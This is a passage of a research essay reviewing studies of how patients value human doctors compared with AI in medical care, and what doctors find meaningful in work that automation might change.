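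The lower reliability ratings reflect doubts about the outcome, so they are not evidence of process value. An older experiment by Longoni and colleagues tried to remove such doubts by telling people that the human and the computer were equally accurate. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* reports that 40% of participants still signed up for a free stress diagnosis from a human and only 26% for one from a computer. This looks more like process value. But some people may have believed that the computer was accurate on average and still doubted that it would be accurate for them, because it would overlook what is particular about their case. Psychologists call this concern "uniqueness neglect".

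Reis and colleagues' participants were also reading about someone else's illness. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) came closer to ordinary care by surveying 1,455 members of a patient advisory panel at Duke University's health system in North Carolina, nearly all of them past or current patients. Respondents read replies to three imaginary messages, about a repeat prescription, a side effect and a scan that might show cancer. As in the Bing Chat study, the researchers separately varied who wrote each reply and who was said to have written it.

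What a reply said affected patients' ratings more than whether they were told a human or an AI had written it. On a five-point scale, patients rated AI-written replies 0.30 points higher than physicians' replies for satisfaction and 0.43 points higher for how cared for they felt. Telling patients that an AI had written the reply lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with naming a human. When patients thought a human had written the reply, 82% were satisfied, compared with 78% when they thought an AI had. The AI's replies tended to be longer and more detailed, which busy doctors would find hard to match.

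Cavalier and colleagues found no sign that patients cared more about having a human author when the news could be cancer than when they needed more tablets. But nobody in the study was actually waiting for a scan result, and reading about a possible tumour in a survey doesn't cause the same fear as facing one, so the finding doesn't establish that seriousness makes no difference.

Going by these figures, a clinic would get its best ratings by having an AI write the replies and putting the doctor's name on them, which gives clinics a reason to hide the AI. Cavalier and colleagues argue against hiding it, because patients have a right to know where information about their care comes from and already have less power than their doctors. When they asked patients to rank five ways of disclosing the AI, the most popular one named the doctor as the author, with support from automated tools. This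 would be accurate only if the doctor had done much of the writing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in real hospital trials, doctors have seldom used AI drafts and have almost always edited the ones they sent.

### Doctors who use AI

The largest effects come from studies that describe a doctor's use of AI without showing any of the resulting care. Chen and Cui (2025), in *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust*, asked 1,762 Americans to imagine having moderate symptoms and considering a visit to "Doctor M", who has average experience. The description either didn't mention AI or said that the doctor didn't use AI tools such as ChatGPT, used them moderately or used them extensively.

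On a five-point scale, people's intention to seek help from Doctor M averaged 3.5 if the doctor used no AI, 3.0 if the description didn't mention AI, 2.4 if the doctor used it moderately and 2.2 if the doctor used it extensively. Trust in the doctor fell too. The drop was about the same for men and women, young and old, and Republicans and Democrats.

A difference of 1.3 points is ten times the label effect in the Duke survey. The main reason is probably that participants knew almost nothing about Doctor M beyond one striking fact, which concerned a general chatbot that many people use for recipes and homework. Patients in the Duke survey could read the reply and see that it was good. The results suggest that clinics should be careful about how they advertise AI, but they are little evidence of how patients would feel after a good appointment with a doctor who used it.

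*More AI, Less Care-Seeking?* (2026) reports a Chinese experiment that varied the AI's role and whether it was a general model such as ChatGPT or one made for medicine. In it, 2,790 people imagined seeing Dr. Zhang, a family doctor with 15 years' experience, about a persistent headache. They rated their willingness to continue seeing the doctor from 1 to 7. The average was 5.94 when the doctor used no AI. When the doctor used AI, the average depended on both its role and its type.

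| What the AI does | General model | Medical model |
|---|---|---|
| Organises the patient's records | 5.24 | 5.58 |
| Suggests a diagnosis, which the doctor checks | 5.19 | 5.38 |
| Makes a plan, which the doctor follows completely | 4.16 | 4.66 |

Patients' willingness changed little when the machine suggested a diagnosis instead of organising records, although diagnosis is much more central to a doctor's work. It fell much more when the doctor no longer made the decision. Patients in this experiment seem to have wanted a doctor who was in charge more than one who worked without machines. Even the lowest average in the table was slightly on the willing side of the scale's midpoint.

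In the last row, though, Dr. Zhang both uses AI and accepts its plan without checking it. Patients might object almost as much if the doctor accepted a hospital specialist's plan unchecked, but the experiment didn't test this. Participants also had no information about the AI's accuracy. If the AI were clearly better than Dr. Zhang, following it completely might be right, and patients who preferred a doctor with the final say would sometimes be choosing a worse diagnosis.

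The participants were not typical of China either. The researchers recruited through online forums and asked people to pass the link on, so two-thirds of the sample were women, and most lived in cities and had a degree. Such people probably know more about AI than average. It is hard to guess whether that makes them more or less wary of it, because experience and knowledge don't seem to affect wariness in the same way.

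### Whether people get used to it

In Chen and Cui's experiment, the gap between doctors with and without AI was smallest among people who often used AI themselves. The aversion may fade with practice, but people who already disliked AI would also use it less, so the comparison can't show that using AI changed anyone's mind. Participants who said they knew a lot about AI were, if anything, more put off by a doctor who used it, though that result could be due to chance.

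Comparing studies from different years doesn't settle whether label effects are fading. Festor and colleagues suggest that their effects may be weak because people are getting used to AI writing. But Zhao's replication was also recent, and it found an effect at least as large as the original. The two studies also used different tasks, and a reader judging advice about a stranger's break-up may never have cared much who wrote it.

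Longer contact might matter more than the passing of years. In most of these experiments, people rate a single message immediately, while the label is still fresh in their minds. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes a study in which people talked about their feelings for 25 minutes and benefited emotionally whether they believed their partner was a human or an AI. Perry's account suggests that this belief could matter more over several years, as a patient learns which of her carers turns up even when it is inconvenient. To test this, researchers would have to follow the same patients from their first encounter with an AI system through a serious illness.

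## What people would pay for a human doctor, and what they do when AI is available

In label experiments, people only rate messages, so the results can show that they prefer a human but not how much they would give up to have one. Economists need that amount to predict how many doctors patients would keep in work. They usually estimate it with a discrete choice experiment, a survey in which people choose between options that differ in several features, including price. The options are hypothetical, but so many people now ask AI about their health that researchers can partly check the survey answers against actual behaviour.

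### How choices become a price

Xu, Fu and Wang (2025), in *Preferences of Patients With Tuberculosis for AI-Assisted Remote Health Management*, surveyed 203 people in the Chinese province of Hubei who were being treated for tuberculosis or had finished treatment. Such patients take drugs at home for months and need regular check-ins. Each person made eight choices, each between two hypothetical monitoring services. For example, one service might offer fortnightly video calls with a physician for ¥25 a month, and the other weekly text messages from an AI, with a physician confirming the results, for ¥50 a month.

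A statistical model then finds the weights that best explain everyone's choices. Each feature adds something to an option's score or takes something away, and the wider the gap between two scores, the more likely people are to choose the higher one. A service run by a physician scored 0.8326 more than one run mainly by AI, and each extra yuan of monthly cost took away 0.0315. Willingness to pay is the first weight divided by the second:

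0.8326 ÷ 0.0315 ≈ ¥26.43 a month

At that price difference, about $7 after adjusting for China's lower prices, someone with average weights would be equally likely to choose either service. The same weights can be used to calculate how demand would fall as the physician became more expensive. The chance of choosing the physician is 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where *g* is the physician's score minus the other service's score.

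| Extra monthly charge for the physician | Gap between the scores | Chance of choosing the physician |
|---|---|---|
| ¥0 | 0.83 | 70% |
| ¥10 | 0.52 | 63% |
| ¥26.43 | 0 | 50% |
| ¥50 | −0.74 | 32% |

With only 203 patients, the true average price could plausibly be anywhere from ¥16 to ¥37. In the model, the weights could differ between patients, and the weight on cost varied enormously. If those weights follow a bell curve, as such models usually assume, about a quarter of the patients would rather have paid more. Some may have taken a high price as a sign of quality, and others may have ignored it because the money was imaginary. On the same assumption, about one patient in nine preferred the AI to the physician.

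A bigger problem is that the study didn't tell patients how accurate each service was. Someone who thought a physician was more likely to notice a dangerous side effect would pay extra even if they didn't care about human contact. The ¥26 therefore mixes process value with outcome value, and the study provides no way to separate them.

In the intermediate service, AI did most of the work and a physician confirmed the results and gave guidance. Patients would pay ¥23.01 a month more for this than for the AI-run service, in which health workers stepped in only when necessary or for key decisions. That is 87% of the extra amount they would pay for the physician-run service, so they would add only about ¥3 a month to have the doctor take charge of the work instead of checking it. This is good news for doctors who are happy to supervise, but a supervisor can look after many more patients, so the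 clinic would need fewer doctors.

### Hong Kong and mainland China

*Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Consultations*, research by Yim, Chung and colleagues for a November 2026 conference, reports much larger sums. In the study, 713 adults in Hong Kong considered hypothetical consultations that varied in provider, waiting time, length, diagnostic accuracy, follow-up and cost. On average, they valued a consultation with AI alone at $66.90 to $157.90 less than one with a human clinician, and they disliked AI-only care more when the medical risk was higher. They valued consultations that combined AI with a human between the two.

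Several things could explain the difference between $7 and $158. The tuberculosis patients mostly had low household incomes, they were valuing a month of routine monitoring, and even their AI-run service had health workers as backup. The highest price they saw was ¥50, so they had little chance to show a very strong preference. Neither figure, then, shows what people would generally pay for a human doctor.

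The Hong Kong study is better evidence of process value because accuracy was a separate feature. In principle, the sums are what people would pay for a human doctor exactly as accurate as the AI, but people may not have believed the AI's accuracy figure or may have doubted that it applied to them.

The same method can estimate how much extra accuracy would offset the preference for a human, by dividing by the weight on a percentage point of accuracy instead of the weight on cost. In Hong Kong, removing the human lowered a consultation's score by 0.56 to 0.82, depending on the specialty. Suppose each percentage point of accuracy added 0.04, an invented figure. A machine would then have to be 14 to 21 points more accurate than the human to make up the difference. If each point added only 0.02, it would have to be 28 to 41 points more accurate. On the typical emergency department cases in Microsoft's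 2026 study, its system led physicians by 33 points (80% to 47%). That lead would overcome the preference in every specialty if each point added 0.04, but only in some if each added 0.02.

Accuracy was the most influential feature in the Hong Kong study, so most people there probably would not insist on a human doctor however much their health suffered, though some might. Yim and colleagues found three groups of respondents, whom they call pragmatic, performance-oriented and AI-averse. An average price can describe such a mixed population badly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of patients would pay up to $300 extra for a human doctor and the other 70% would pay up to $10. The average is $97, which is far from the most that either group would pay. If a clinic charged $97 extra for a human doctor, 30% of its patients would pay it, and hardly any of them would stop if the charge doubled.

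People in the AI-averse group also knew the most about AI. This counts against the idea that resistance comes mainly from ignorance, although people who already dislike a technology may read more about it.

In *Large Language Model-Enabled Medical Consultation in China*, Ma, Liu and colleagues put similar choices to 1,034 members of the public and 826 health workers on the mainland in late 2025. The choices covered chronic disease, acute illness, cancer and sexually transmitted infections, and neither group liked a chatbot on its own for any of them. The public preferred a service in which a clinician reviewed the chatbot's advice and, all else being equal, liked an in-person visit to a physician best.

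Health workers valued the physician more than the public did. For cancer, the in-person physician had a weight of 0.358 among health workers and 0.172 among the public. Health workers were also more likely to reject both services on offer. They did so in 8.7% of choices about acute illness, while the public did so in less than 5% of choices in every situation.

Part of this gap may be a statistical effect. These models estimate larger weights on everything for people who answer more consistently, and health workers may have had firmer views. If the gap is real, health workers may know more about what can go wrong without a doctor in the room, or they may be overrating work like their own. In either case, a hospital that asked its staff how much patients want to see a doctor would probably get an answer that was too high.

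### How much a better machine can make up for

In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) compared how an AI's performance and a clinician's presence affect people's choice of clinic visit. They asked 3,000 American adults to imagine having a rash that could be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. At the clinic, a booth would photograph the rash and an AI would make an initial diagnosis. Each person chose six times between two such visits, which cost the same but differed in how good the AI was, whether a clinician was present, who had approved the AI and what data it was trained on.

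A clinician's presence raised the chance that people would choose a visit by 18.4 percentage points. Compared with an AI that was worse than a general practitioner, one as good as a general practitioner raised it by 19.1 points, one as good as a specialist by 24.8 points, and one better than a specialist by 32.5 points. Bracic and colleagues conclude that performance mattered most. The University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby* emphasizes the clinician instead.

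Adding the effects together supports both readings. The sums in this table show how many percentage points each combination of features adds to the chance of choosing a visit. They are a rough guide, because the study measured only the average effect of each feature.

| How good the AI is | No clinician | Clinician present |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than a general practitioner | 0 | 18.4 |
| As good as a general practitioner | 19.1 | 37.5 |
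| As good as a specialist | 24.8 | 43.2 |
| Better than a specialist | 32.5 | 50.9 |

People would choose an AI that performs at a general practitioner's level with a clinician over one that outperforms specialists without a clinician. Improving the AI from the first level to the second adds only 13.4 points, less than adding a clinician does. Performance matters more than a clinician across the full scale, mainly because the scale starts so low. People would therefore choose an excellent AI alone over a poor one with a clinician. The comparison starting at a general practitioner's level is more relevant, because today's best systems already match general practitioners at much of diagnosis.

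The clinician's presence also raised people's trust in the diagnosis, which suggests that many saw the clinician as a check on the machine and may not have wanted one for company. Other checks helped too. Approval by the Food and Drug Administration, the American regulator, and certification by the Mayo Clinic, a famous hospital group, each added 11.1 points, while certification by a local hospital added 7.8. The respondents were also choosing a "clinician", which could mean a nurse or a doctor. A rash is not very frightening, and they might have cared more about who was in the room if the diagnosis could have been cancer.

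Accuracy tends to matter a great deal to participants in discrete choice experiments on medical AI. Researchers had published 28 of these experiments by March 2026, and effectiveness was most often the feature that influenced choices most. All 28 used hypothetical choices, and none tested whether people later acted as they had said they would.

### Why art prints are a poor guide

Imas and Graelin Mandel collected real bids, though for art prints rather than medical care. The prints differed in how much AI had contributed and in whether there was one copy or many. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44% and an AI-made one by 21%. Imas thinks this is because AI work seems easy to reproduce, even when only one copy exists.

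The result concerns the extra value of exclusivity, which patients have little reason to want from medical care. A collector may enjoy a print more because nobody else has it, and the artist is also part of what the collector buys. The woman with the tight chest mostly wants to know what is wrong with her heart, and a correct answer is just as useful to her if many other people can get one as good.

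Imas argues that the point extends beyond art to nurses and therapists, because their attention, memory and warmth are part of the service. That may well be true, but the experiment did not measure it. A patient can want her doctor's full attention for 20 minutes and not mind if other patients get the same. The print result might apply to private doctors who advertise a short patient list, though many of their patients are probably paying to be seen sooner.

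How people rate something can also differ from what they will pay for it with real money. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, had 654 people read part of a short story that they thought a human or an AI had written. People rated the story lower when they thought it came from an AI, but they were willing to pay as much to finish it. A short story is very different from a diagnosis, but the result is a reason to look at what patients do as well as what they say.

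### How many people ask AI about their health

About a third of American adults now use AI for health information or advice. KFF (2026), a health research organisation, found that 32% had done so in the past year, with 29% using it for physical health and 16% for mental health. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026 for *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* and found that 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults used them to work out what was causing their symptoms. In KFF's polls, the share of adults who used chatbots for health information at least once a month rose from 17% in 2024 to 29% in 2026.

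Far more people still consult doctors than AI. KFF found that 80% of adults had sought information or advice from a health professional in the past year. When YouGov asked Americans where they turn first with a health question, 24% named a search engine, 22% a health professional and only 8% an AI tool. These figures probably understate AI's role, because search engines now often put an AI-written summary above their results.

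The best evidence on people's reasons comes from a survey of 5,660 adults by the polling company Gallup and West Health, a group of American non-profits. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI Before, After, and Sometimes Instead of* (2026) lists the reasons given by people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days. Respondents could give more than one reason.

| Reason for using AI | Share of recent users |
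|---|---|
| Wanted answers quickly | 71% |
| Preferred to do their own research before seeing a doctor | 59% |
| Wanted help outside normal hours | 42% |
| Didn't want to pay for a visit | 27% |
| Had no time to make an appointment | 21% |
| Had felt dismissed or ignored by a provider | 21% |
| Were too embarrassed to talk to a person | 18% |
| Couldn't reach a doctor or other provider | 16% |
| Couldn't afford a visit | 14% |

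Most of these reasons have little to do with whether people prefer talking to a human. If a good doctor had been available immediately and for free, many of these people might have asked the doctor instead.

Embarrassment is a reason to prefer a machine even when a doctor is free. Estimates of how many people it affects vary widely with how researchers ask. In West Health's survey, 18% of recent users were too embarrassed to talk to a person. In KFF's, 36% of users said a major reason was that they felt more comfortable looking things up privately. Pew found that 18% of all adults, or about half of those who use chatbots for health, did so for information they were uncomfortable talking about. So process value can count against doctors as well as for them. A discrete choice experiment that reports only the average price people would pay for a human doctor obscures this, because those who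 would pay to avoid one partly offset those who would pay to see one.

Patients who have felt dismissed also have a reason to avoid doctors, but their complaint is about particular doctors. A patient whose last doctor ignored her may still want a human who listens.

### Who goes without a doctor

Most people who use AI for health also see a doctor. According to West Health, 84% of recent users still saw a health provider, while 14% skipped a visit because of what the AI told them. Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, project this 14% to 14 million adults, but that number looks too high. Based on the survey, about 66 million adults had ever used AI for health, and 14% of them would be about 9 million. The 14% covers only people who had used it in the past 30 days, a smaller group, so the total should be lower still.

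KFF's figures look more dramatic than West Health's, but West Health's are a better measure of lost visits because it asked about visits that people would otherwise have made. KFF found that 58% of people who had asked AI about their physical health later saw a doctor or other provider about it, while only 42% of those who had asked about their mental health saw a mental health professional. Many of the rest may never have needed an appointment, such as someone who learned from a chatbot that a bruise would fade by itself.

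KFF found that 21% of all adults under 30 had asked AI about their physical health in the past year and not followed up with a doctor, about twice the share of older adults. Young adults also had more trouble getting care. Among users under 30, 38% said a major reason they used AI was that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment, compared with 6% of users aged 50 and over.

The poorest users are the most likely to turn to AI because they can't pay for a doctor's visit. In the West Health survey, 32% of recent users with household incomes under $24,000 gave this reason, compared with 2% of those on $180,000 or more. Yet Pew found that 48% of upper-income adults use chatbots for health, compared with 28% of lower-income adults. The two findings are compatible if richer people mostly use AI to get more out of their doctors, while some poorer people use it because they have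 no doctor to see.

This complicates the economists' prediction that human care could become a luxury. Some poor Americans already rely on AI because they can't afford a human doctor, but so far the rich use both AI and human doctors rather than avoiding AI.

### Using a machine without trusting it

People don't need to trust AI much to use it. In the West Health survey, a third of recent users trusted the health information they got, a third distrusted it and the rest were neutral. Only 4% trusted it strongly, and 11% thought the AI had recommended something unsafe. A free answer can be worth having even if it is often wrong, as long as the person can check it with a doctor. It is more worrying when someone who can't afford a doctor acts on advice she doesn't trust.

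The same combination appears among people who are seriously ill. *Lower trust in artificial intelligence than physicians coexists with high willingness* reports on men whose doctors were monitoring their prostate cancer but not yet treating it. They trusted AI less than physicians but were very willing to have AI help manage their care. So low trust in a survey is weak evidence that patients will refuse AI when a doctor offers it.

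Trust in AI is higher among people who have used it. KFF found that 69% of those who had asked it about their physical health trusted it a great deal or a fair amount for health information, compared with 18% of those who had not. In 2024 surveys of 10,035 people, described in The ASCO Post's *Most People Trust AI Less Than Physicians, Survey Finds*, only 15.1% trusted an AI diagnosis at least as much as a professional's, but people who had used AI were again more trusting. As in Chen and Cui's experiment, it is unclear whether using AI built the trust or the trust led people to use it.

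### What is left once other reasons are removed

A patient who pays more for a human doctor may be paying for several things besides human care. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she would pay $100 extra to see a doctor instead of an AI. She would pay only $60 extra if she had good evidence that the AI was just as accurate, $45 if a hospital also agreed to compensate her for the AI's mistakes, and $30 if the AI could also prescribe and refer her as quickly as the doctor. Only that last $30 reflects a preference for human care. The other $70 would disappear as the technology and the law improved, so doctors could not rely on it for a living.

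Distrust of AI's accuracy probably explains a large part of the sums that people name. It would explain why people in Hong Kong paid more to avoid AI when the risk was higher, since a mistake would do more harm, and why a regulator's approval made Americans more willing to choose an AI. But a frightened patient may also want human company more, so the Hong Kong result doesn't rule out a preference for human doctors that is separate from accuracy and grows with the risk.

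Researchers have studied responsibility less, though it was the most important feature in discrete choice experiments in Denmark and Singapore. Participants may have wanted someone to blame, or they may have thought that doctors take more care over decisions they have to answer for, in which case their preference was also about outcomes.

Chan and Cutler's *AI as Doctors* (2026) describes a study in which 2,400 Americans choose between an AI consultation and a doctor's visit, with the price changing after each answer until they switch. The scenarios vary the wait, who is liable for the AI's errors, whether the AI can prescribe, how well it performs compared with doctors, and whether the doctor is the patient's usual one or a stranger. The results are not yet available.

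The last comparison may matter most for doctors. If people would pay a lot for their usual doctor but little for a new one, they value the relationship more than simply having a human doctor. A family doctor who has seen the same patients for 20 years would then have a much more secure job than a doctor in a walk-in clinic.

Sales figures could eventually provide better evidence than any survey, but only from a service that offers both a human doctor and an AI. Urwin's *AI Is America's New Doctor* describes medical chatbots as faster and easier to reach than doctors, so a company that sells only AI consultations can't tell whether its customers wanted a machine or just an answer that day. A clinic could find out by offering both at the same price, with the same wait and the same compensation for mistakes, and then raising the price of the human doctor until patients began to switch.

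## What doctors say makes their work meaningful

Even if patients paid enough to keep human doctors in work, the doctors might not find the remaining job worth doing. Surveys and interviews show which parts of their work doctors value now, but they record only how meaningful the work feels, and nearly all the doctors in them still make their own diagnoses. The effect of automation on each source of meaning would depend on whether the meaning comes from the doctor's skill, her relationships with patients or the results of treatment.

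### The puzzle and the patient

For *What primary care physicians in Germany consider meaningful and meaningless work* (2026), Coleman, Stortz and colleagues interviewed 17 GPs and 7 paediatricians about recent situations at work. The doctors found meaning in using their expertise independently, for example to work out what was wrong or decide whether a hospital stay would do more harm than good. They also found it in trusting relationships, often lasting many years, with patients who felt reassured and were sometimes very grateful.

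These two sources of meaning often matter to the same person. One GP said that work always felt meaningful when a patient had an interesting problem to figure out, but was most meaningful "when there is a relationship". If a machine made the diagnoses, doctors like this one would lose some, but not all, of what they value.

Results matter too, mainly when doctors feel they caused them. Another GP enjoyed seeing patients' test results improve because it showed that the work was succeeding. Owen-Boukra, Burford and colleagues (2026), in *GP workforce sustainability to maximise effective and equitable patient care*, reviewed 190 documents on British general practice. They found that GPs reported the most meaning when they felt competent, and after consultations in which they thought their own contribution had led to a good outcome. This fits Danaher and Nyholm's view that an achievement depends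 partly on how far the person caused the result. If software chose the treatment, a doctor can be glad that her patient recovered, but she can't take much of the credit.

Doctors' relationships with patients look safer from automation, although they depend partly on skill. A patient may trust her doctor because the doctor has been right before, and the doctors Coleman and colleagues studied liked patients to recognise their expertise. The British review also found that GPs use their knowledge of a patient's life to make better decisions. If a machine made those decisions, GPs would no longer need that knowledge for this purpose, though knowing the patient well could still comfort them both.

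The German doctors' examples of meaningless work were mostly paperwork. One had to see patients with colds only because they needed a sick note. Another spent Sunday mornings replacing patients' names with codes, and a third had to justify sick leave to an insurer for a woman in her early thirties who was having chemotherapy. According to figures that Coleman and colleagues cite, German GPs work about 53 hours a week and see 253 patients for about 8 minutes each. That adds up to 34 hours with patients and leaves 19 for everything else. Software that took over much of the paperwork could therefore make the job feel more meaningful.

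It would help less with another complaint, that some doctors felt used when patients came only for a sick note they didn't need. A doctor whom people saw only because the law required her signature might feel that way all day.

We can't tell from the interviews how common these views are, because most of the doctors the researchers contacted never replied, and some who took part had recruited colleagues, who may have shared their frustrations. But some of the 183 GPs interviewed in eight countries for *Which positive factors give general practitioners job satisfaction* also expressed a love of the work itself. One in Belgium said, "I work for pleasure," and planned to stop when the work was no longer a pleasure.

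### Whether doctors want more time to talk

A Norwegian survey suggests that many GPs would welcome only some of the conversations with patients that optimists often say automation will give doctors time for. In *What professional activities do general practitioners find most meaningful?* (2013), Halvorsen, Edwards and colleagues report asking GPs in 2009 to rate 20 activities from 1 (not meaningful) to 5 (very meaningful). Each GP also chose three activities to spend more time on and three to spend less time on. The table shows some of the answers from the 1,308 who responded.

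| Activity | Rated it 4 or 5 | Wanted more time for it | Wanted less time for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday symptoms, such as infections or chest pain | 94% | 46% | 3% |
| Chronic physical diseases | 93% | 57% | 2% |
| Care of dying patients | 80% | 16% | 1% |
| Psychosocial problems, such as marital crises | 49% | 7% | 19% |
| Medically unexplained symptoms | 44% | 5% | 28% |
| Health certificates | 16% | 0% | 50% |

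The GPs liked diagnosing and treating disease best. They were much less keen on problems that call for a lot of listening and offer little to diagnose or cure. If machines took over diagnosis and left doctors with problems such as marital crises and unexplained pain, many of these GPs would have lost the work they liked best.

Care of the dying is an important exception, because four in five GPs found it meaningful although they could not cure the patient. This care takes medical skill, for instance to relieve pain, so it is more than keeping the patient company. But it suggests that doctors can find great meaning in their work even when there is no difficult diagnosis to make, if the patient is seriously ill and they can still help.

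Every GP saw the activities in the same order, and the later ones tended to get lower ratings for meaning, so the order could have exaggerated the differences. However, Halvorsen and colleagues found no significant link between the order and the GPs' choices about time, which show much the same pattern. A more basic limit is that treating chest pain includes both solving a puzzle and calming a frightened person, and the GPs could not rate the two separately.

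### How much of the best part a doctor needs

Doctors might not need to spend most of their time on the work they value most. In *Career Fit and Burnout Among Academic Faculty* (2009), Shanafelt, West and colleagues surveyed 465 doctors in the internal medicine department of the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. When asked which part of their work was most meaningful, 68% named patient care, 19% research, 9% teaching and 3% administration. The researchers counted doctors as burned out if they scored high on emotional exhaustion or detachment from patients. Among doctors who spent less than a fifth of their time on their most meaningful activity, 53.8% were burned out, compared with 29.9% of the others.

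| Share of time on the most meaningful activity | Burned out |
|---|---|
| Less than 5% | 53% |
| 5–10% | 61% |
| 11–20% | 38% |
| More than 20% | 29% |

Most of the difference appears at around 10% of a doctor's time, or half a day a week. Over the full range, the time doctors spent on their most meaningful activity had almost no correlation with burnout scores. If the threshold is real, a hospital could protect its doctors fairly cheaply by reserving a day a week for the work each finds most meaningful.

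There are good reasons to doubt this, though. Shanafelt and colleagues tried many cut-off points before choosing 20%, which made them more likely to find a pattern by chance, and only 52 doctors fell below it. Burnout could also have come first, if exhausted doctors gave up their research or teaching. And doctors who named patient care spent on average 67% of their time on it, so those below the threshold were probably mostly people who wanted to teach or do research. The study is therefore weak evidence about what would happen to a doctor who loved diagnosis and could no longer do it.

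Specialists who rarely meet patients could lose more meaning to automation than family doctors. A pathologist's meaning presumably comes mostly from skill, and from knowing that a correct reading changed someone's treatment. If a machine read the slides better, both sources of meaning would weaken, and the pathologist would have no long relationships with patients to make up for it. Surveys hardly cover such doctors, so this is an inference from what the job involves. The enthusiasm for research among some Mayo Clinic doctors suggests that some of these specialists might be happy to teach, study disease or design the tests instead.

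### Burnout and the sense of a calling

In *Association Between Physician Burnout and Identification With Medicine as a Calling*, Jager, Tutty and Kao (2017) asked American doctors six true-or-false questions about whether they saw medicine as a calling. Smith lists the questions in *Burnout's other dimension*. They include whether the work is rewarding, whether it makes the world a better place, and whether the doctor would carry on unpaid if money were no concern. Of the 2,263 doctors who answered, 28.5% reported some burnout (Medical Xpress, *Physician burnout eroding sense of calling*, 2017).

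Becker's Hospital Review reports in *Study: Burned out physicians less likely to view medicine as their 'calling'* that more than 93% of the doctors surveyed found their work rewarding, but only 44% would have continued without pay. The rest weren't necessarily working mainly for money. They were answering about the job as it was, including the long hours and paperwork, and a doctor can love medicine and still prefer to retire.

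Burned-out doctors were less likely to agree with any of the six statements. Smith reports that 93% of doctors with no symptoms of burnout would choose the same work life again, compared with 32% of those who were completely burned out. It is unclear whether exhaustion wears down a sense of calling or a strong calling protects people from exhaustion. The questions also overlap, since someone worn out by a job is unlikely to call it rewarding.

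A sense of calling could make automation either easier or harder for doctors to accept. A doctor who mainly wants sick people to get well has reason to welcome a machine that diagnoses better, but one who feels called to heal them personally may suffer more from automation than a colleague who treats medicine as a job. The survey results don't distinguish between these two kinds of doctor. The survey dates from 2014 and 2015, when its researchers worried that electronic records and performance-linked pay threatened the calling, according to AMA's *As physician well-being falls, rewards of medicine fade*.

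### What thanks do for doctors

Doctors often mention gratitude when they talk about meaning. Scheepers, Silkens and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between job demands, job resources and patient-related burnout among physicians*, surveyed 465 Dutch hospital doctors about exhaustion from working with patients and asked them to rate their relationships with patients, including how much gratitude and personal connection they felt. Those who rated these relationships higher were somewhat less exhausted.

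Good relationships also seemed to make bureaucracy easier to bear. Among doctors with relatively poor relationships, each extra point of bureaucracy on a five-point scale went with 0.21 points more exhaustion. The figure was 0.10 for doctors with average relationships and close to zero for those with good ones. But the survey took place at a single time, and exhaustion could also have worsened relationships, since an exhausted doctor may be short with patients and get fewer thanks as a result. Opportunities to learn and develop had a slightly stronger link with low exhaustion than relationships did, which suggests that doctors need to feel skilled as well as appreciated.

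In *Effect of positive feedback from patients on resident doctor's well-being*, Saikia (2025) followed 100 trainee doctors in India for six months and found that those whom patients thanked more often were less exhausted. This is weak evidence that thanks reduce exhaustion, because happier doctors may earn more thanks or notice them more. The paper also contradicts itself about whether thanks reduced doctors' detachment from patients.

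In *Expressions of Gratitude and Medical Team Performance* (2019), Arieh Riskin and colleagues tested whether receiving thanks affects how well medical teams perform. In their experiment, 43 teams of two doctors and two nurses from newborn intensive care units handled simulated emergencies. The teams came from hospitals in Israel, according to Smith Brain Trust (2019). The researchers randomly assigned each team to receive thanks from the mother of a premature baby, from a medical expert, from both or from neither. Outside judges then scored the teams' performance.

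Lin and Ross (2019), in *Maternal gratitude linked to improved medical staff functioning*, report that teams that heard the mother's thanks scored higher for planning treatment and for helpful behaviour than teams that heard neutral remarks from a mother. *Patient gratitude can positively affect care team performance*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that most of the improvement came from sharing information more, and that the mother's thanks accounted for 40% of the variation in information sharing. The expert's praise had little effect, according to Medical Xpress (2019).

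The effect is surprisingly large for one message, and it could easily be an overestimate because each group had only about 11 teams. The experiment also measured how well people worked in a simulation, not whether they found their work more meaningful or stayed in it longer. But it is the best evidence that thanks from a patient's family can affect doctors and nurses, and are not just more common where working conditions are good.

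The mother had not met these teams in the way patients' families normally do. Tel Aviv University's *Seminar in Organisational Behaviour* describes her as thanking teams *like* the one that had treated her child. So people can apparently benefit from thanks for something their colleagues did. They might not benefit in the same way from thanks for something a machine did, because they could not see it as an achievement of people like themselves. Nobody appears to have tested this. A doctor could still deserve thanks for her kindness, as some philosophers of gratitude would argue, but to benefit from those thanks she would have to believe that the patient was thanking her for being kind.

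Doctors can't always take a patient's gratitude as a sign that they have done well. *Gratitude in Health Care* (Day, Robert and Rafferty, 2020) reviewed 56 studies from several disciplines and found little agreement on what gratitude is or how to study it. Some of the studies describe it as adding joy and meaning to a doctor's work. Others describe patients who feel indebted for help they can never repay, or who give presents in the hope of special treatment. In Hungary, patients still commonly make "gratitude payments" to doctors, which one researcher regards as corruption.

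Exercises in which staff write letters of thanks to other people test whether *feeling* grateful is good for doctors. Even if the exercises work well, they don't show that doctors need thanks from patients.

### Whether AI feels like a threat

In *Identity Threats as a Reason for Resistance to Artificial Intelligence*, Jussupow, Spohrer and Heinzl (2022) asked whether AI threatens doctors' professional identity, meaning their sense of their expertise, autonomy and recognised role. They surveyed 164 medical students and 42 experienced doctors between 2017 and 2019. The researchers described "Sherlock", a system modelled on IBM's Watson, which recommended treatments and agreed with leading cancer specialists 90% of the time.

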